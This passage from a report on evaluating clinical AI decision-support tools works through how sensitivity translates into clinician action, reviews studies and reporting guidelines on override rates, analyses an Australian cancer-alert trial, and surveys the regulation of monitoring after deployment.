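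Accuracy-only and human-centred evaluation can each miss what the other finds. In Thailand, the retinal AI detected more disease than the specialists did, but fieldworkers saw nurses struggle with rejected photographs and slow uploads. In Kenya, clinicians approved of nearly all the advice they rated, and only a separate panel of doctors identified the harmful responses.

### From sensitivity to action

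Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease and are eligible for an AI test with 90% sensitivity. Clinicians use the test on 30% of eligible patients and act on half of the positive results.

| Step | Share | Patients remaining | Does an accuracy study observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinician uses the AI** | 30% | 300 | No |
| **AI flags the disease** | 90% | 270 | Yes |
| **Clinician acts on the flag** | 50% | 135 | No |

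$$0.30 \times 0.90 \times 0.50 = 0.135$$

The tool leads to action for 13.5% of patients with the disease, although its published sensitivity is 90%. Making the AI perfect would raise the 13.5% to only 15%. Either doubling the tool's use or persuading clinicians to act on every flag would raise it to 27%.

The calculation assumes that whether a patient has the disease doesn't affect clinicians' choices of whom to test and which flags to follow. In practice, clinicians often test the patients they are worried about, as GPs probably did with the AI stethoscope. More than 30% of the patients with the disease would then get the test.

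The last step, in which clinicians act on or override the flags, is even less certain. When the disease is rare, most flags are false alarms, so the half that clinicians act on could include all 270 true cases or none of them. Clinicians could therefore act on flags for anywhere from 0% to 27% of patients with the disease, even if sensitivity, use and the override rate stayed the same.

Some of the 135 patients would have had the next test even without the AI. At the Mayo Clinic, 38% of flagged patients in usual care had a heart scan even though their clinicians never saw the flag. If clinicians would have investigated 40% of the 270 flagged patients (108 people) anyway, the AI accounts for only 27 of the 135 tests. Measuring this added effect requires a comparison group, so neither an accuracy study nor a set of interviews can do it.

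### Eleven studies and no override rates

In a review published in October 2026, Naye and colleagues looked for studies that compared AI decision support in primary care with usual care or older software. From 4,074 database records and further searching, they found 11 studies, including the Mayo trial. They judged the risk of bias to be high in all four randomised trials, serious in one of the other seven studies, and critical, the worst grade, in the remaining six.

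According to the review, none of the 11 reported how often clinicians agreed with, overrode or relied on the AI. Only six gave the number of clinicians who took part, and four of those gave no other information about the clinicians.

The finding is a little too sweeping. The review includes Rushlow and colleagues' analysis of the Mayo trial, which measured how often 165 clinicians ordered a scan after a positive result. Another study used machine learning to hide shingles vaccination reminders that clinicians were likely to ignore, and counted how many of the remaining reminders they responded to. The studies did not count right and wrong AI results along with the clinician's response to each.

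Naye and colleagues searched the databases on 27 June 2025, almost 16 months before their review appeared, so they missed the main results of the British stethoscope trial and the 2026 Kenyan trial. In the Kenyan trial, physicians judged 1,000 red alerts and what clinicians did about them. That analysis contains much of what the review found missing, and it comes from outside the high-income countries that supplied all 11 of the review's studies.

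Naye and colleagues also excluded preprints, institutional reports and studies with no comparison group, which rules out the Thai fieldwork and the Mayo interviews. They left out AI delivered alongside another intervention, as in Penda's 2025 rollout, which combined software with coaching and peer ranking. These rules suit a review of whether AI works, because they make it easier to attribute an effect to the software, but they remove the kinds of study in which researchers often record clinicians' reactions. The review is therefore good evidence that comparative studies up to mid-2025 neglected reliance, but weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

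This neglect makes some results hard to interpret. In one of the randomised trials, Norwegian physiotherapists used an AI that suggested treatments based on similar past patients. After 12 weeks, their patients reported no less pain than patients whose physiotherapists didn't have the AI. Naye and colleagues say the physiotherapists used the AI mainly to support what they already did. Without a record of how often they agreed with it, we can't tell whether its suggestions rarely differed from their own plans, or often differed and were set aside.

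### What researchers should report about users

Existing guidelines could fill some of the gap. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out DECIDE-AI, a checklist for the first small studies in which an AI affects the care of real patients. After long debate, the 151 experts who contributed decided that the clinicians using an AI count as participants in the study, partly because a user's experience can change how well the AI works.

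The full checklist appears in Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* Researchers should describe how they recruited and trained users, how often users ran the AI, and how their performance changed with practice. Item 12, the closest to this subject, covers users' agreement with the AI, any departures from its recommendations and the reasons for them, and cases in which the AI changed a user's mind.

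The checklist does not include trust. The experts thought it essential to understand how trust changes over time, but there was no generally accepted way to measure it. Vasey and colleagues also explain that researchers who didn't study learning curves can satisfy the learning-curve item by saying so and giving a reason. A paper could therefore comply fully and contain no data on reliance.

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (CONSORT-AI, 2020) adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. Three are useful here: what part users played in preparing the AI's input and what expertise they needed, how the AI's output contributed to decisions, and what errors the AI made. According to the accompanying notes, researchers should also report any difference between how clinicians made decisions and how the protocol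 intended them to, but no item requires an override rate.

Estimates of compliance vary widely. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) examined trials from across medicine. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025) covered primary care, and *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) covered newer tools, nearly all based on large language models.

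| Review | Reports | Described users' part in handling the input | Reported on AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Martindale and colleagues** | 65 | 97% | 77% |
| **Zhong and colleagues** | 19 | 79% | 11% |
| **Ko and colleagues** | 74 | 34% | 36% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if it didn't apply to the trial, while Ko and colleagues counted an item only if the report answered all of its sub-questions. So the table doesn't show that reporting has got worse, though 2 out of 19 is still a poor result for error analysis in primary care.

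Zhong and colleagues found that 14 of their 19 trials explained how the AI's output contributed to decisions. But researchers could presumably meet this reporting item by describing what clinicians were supposed to do with the output, without reporting what they did.

Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues checked 19 studies of AI for glaucoma against the DECIDE-AI reporting checklist. On average, the studies reported 30% of the AI-specific items. None described how users were trained, how often they used the AI or how they improved with practice. But many of the studies were published before the checklist, and the reviewers counted a study as a clinical evaluation if patients had given informed consent. Several of the 19 seem to have tested algorithms on eye scans, with no clinician acting on the results. If so, they were accuracy studies that the review misclassified, and they had no users to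 describe.

### Why an Australian trial found no effect

Future Health Today is software for Australian general practices that looks for patients whose blood tests suggest a risk of undiagnosed cancer. It applies fixed rules, rather than machine learning, to three kinds of result: signs of anaemia or iron deficiency, a high platelet count, and a raised level of PSA, a marker for prostate cancer.

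In *Future Health Today and patients at risk of undiagnosed cancer*, Chima, Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) randomised practices to this software or to a version for kidney disease. After a year, 76% of flagged patients in the cancer group had received the recommended follow-up, compared with 70% in the control group. After adjustment, the difference was 2.6 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to 7.9).

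The researchers had planned for follow-up of only 30% in the control group and hoped for a rise of 20 points. With 70% already followed up, there was much less room for improvement. This ceiling effect is their main explanation, and it is good but incomplete, because 889 patients in the cancer group still had no recorded follow-up. The definition of follow-up was also generous, since repeating the blood test or noting a relevant symptom could count.

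A second team with many of the same members studied how the 21 practices in the cancer group used the software. Chima, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a Quality Improvement and Clinical Decision Support Tool*, found that most practices used only the prompt, which appeared when someone opened a patient's record. They largely ignored the audit tool, which listed every flagged patient but required staff to log in to a web page and work through several steps. This could explain some of the 889, because the prompt couldn't help patients whose records nobody opened, and the audit tool was designed to find them.

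The team found other problems. Five practices began with the software on a single computer. Nine of the staff leading the work left during the trial, which took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. Three inner-city practices with young patients had little use for cancer prompts, and one practice had only 14 flagged patients all year. Some GPs doubted the platelet alerts because the software flagged counts above 400, while some laboratories considered anything up to 450 normal. A GP who overrode such an alert might have thought the software was faulty, when its threshold had been set lower on purpose.

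An accuracy study of the software would have found none of this. The trial alone could not have shown whether GPs had rejected the prompts, never seen them or not needed them. The process evaluation suggests that rejection was not the main reason, since GPs reported finding the prompts acceptable and 18 of the 21 practices chose to keep the software. The team analysed the interviews before they knew the trial's result, so they couldn't tailor the explanation to fit it.

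The team still couldn't tell how much each problem mattered. Sixteen of the 25 interviews were with practice managers, who don't decide whether to investigate a patient, and the team reported its interviews with clinicians separately. Only 12 people returned the usability survey. The software's usage records were too incomplete to analyse, so there is no count of the prompts GPs saw or overrode.

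### Why accuracy still comes first

Human-centred studies often have weaknesses like these. They tend to be small and local, and the people who run them often built the tool or work for the company that did. Google employees led the Thai fieldwork, for example. Participants may be reluctant to criticise a tool in front of its makers. Researchers may also change the tool partway through, as Google's did with its rule on unreadable photographs. Vasey and colleagues defend such changes in early studies because they can improve the final version, but the results then come from several versions of the tool.

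In an accuracy study, researchers can run an algorithm on thousands of stored images without taking up clinicians' time or putting patients at risk. They can also test competing products on the same images, as in the comparison of seven algorithms on retinal photographs of American veterans. It would be unrealistic to install all seven in similar clinics and observe the results.

It also makes sense to do accuracy studies first. Vasey and colleagues compare developing medical AI to developing a drug, which starts with laboratory work, then moves to small studies in patients and finally to large trials. There is little point in studying how nurses respond to an AI that misses half of all cases. A study of calibration also has to include an accuracy study, to establish when the AI is right.

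Vasey and colleagues warn that small differences between the patients an AI learned from and those in the clinic can change its performance a great deal. After an early accuracy study, researchers therefore need to check accuracy again in the clinic, where they could also record clinicians' responses with little extra effort.

### Monitoring use after deployment

Regulators pay more attention to whether a device is safe than to how clinicians use its results. Makers of new medical devices usually have to evaluate usability before sale. After sale, the US Food and Drug Administration requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, but a doctor ignoring a correct alert is not a malfunction. Hospitals also have reporting duties, but physicians' offices do not.

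The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to design them so that the people overseeing them can override the output and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must monitor them and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In England, the NHS safety standard DCB0160 requires health organisations to manage the clinical risks of the software they deploy, which could include over-reliance.

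None of these rules requires anyone to publish override rates or check whether the overrides were right. Naye and colleagues want evaluators to report override patterns and to keep monitoring during routine use. They also describe proposals for "algorithmovigilance", which would track harm from algorithms much as health services track drug side effects, but say these are only partly in practice. The kind of logs the AI Act covers might show how often clinicians ran an AI and what results it gave, but not whether clinicians were right to reject the results they rejected.
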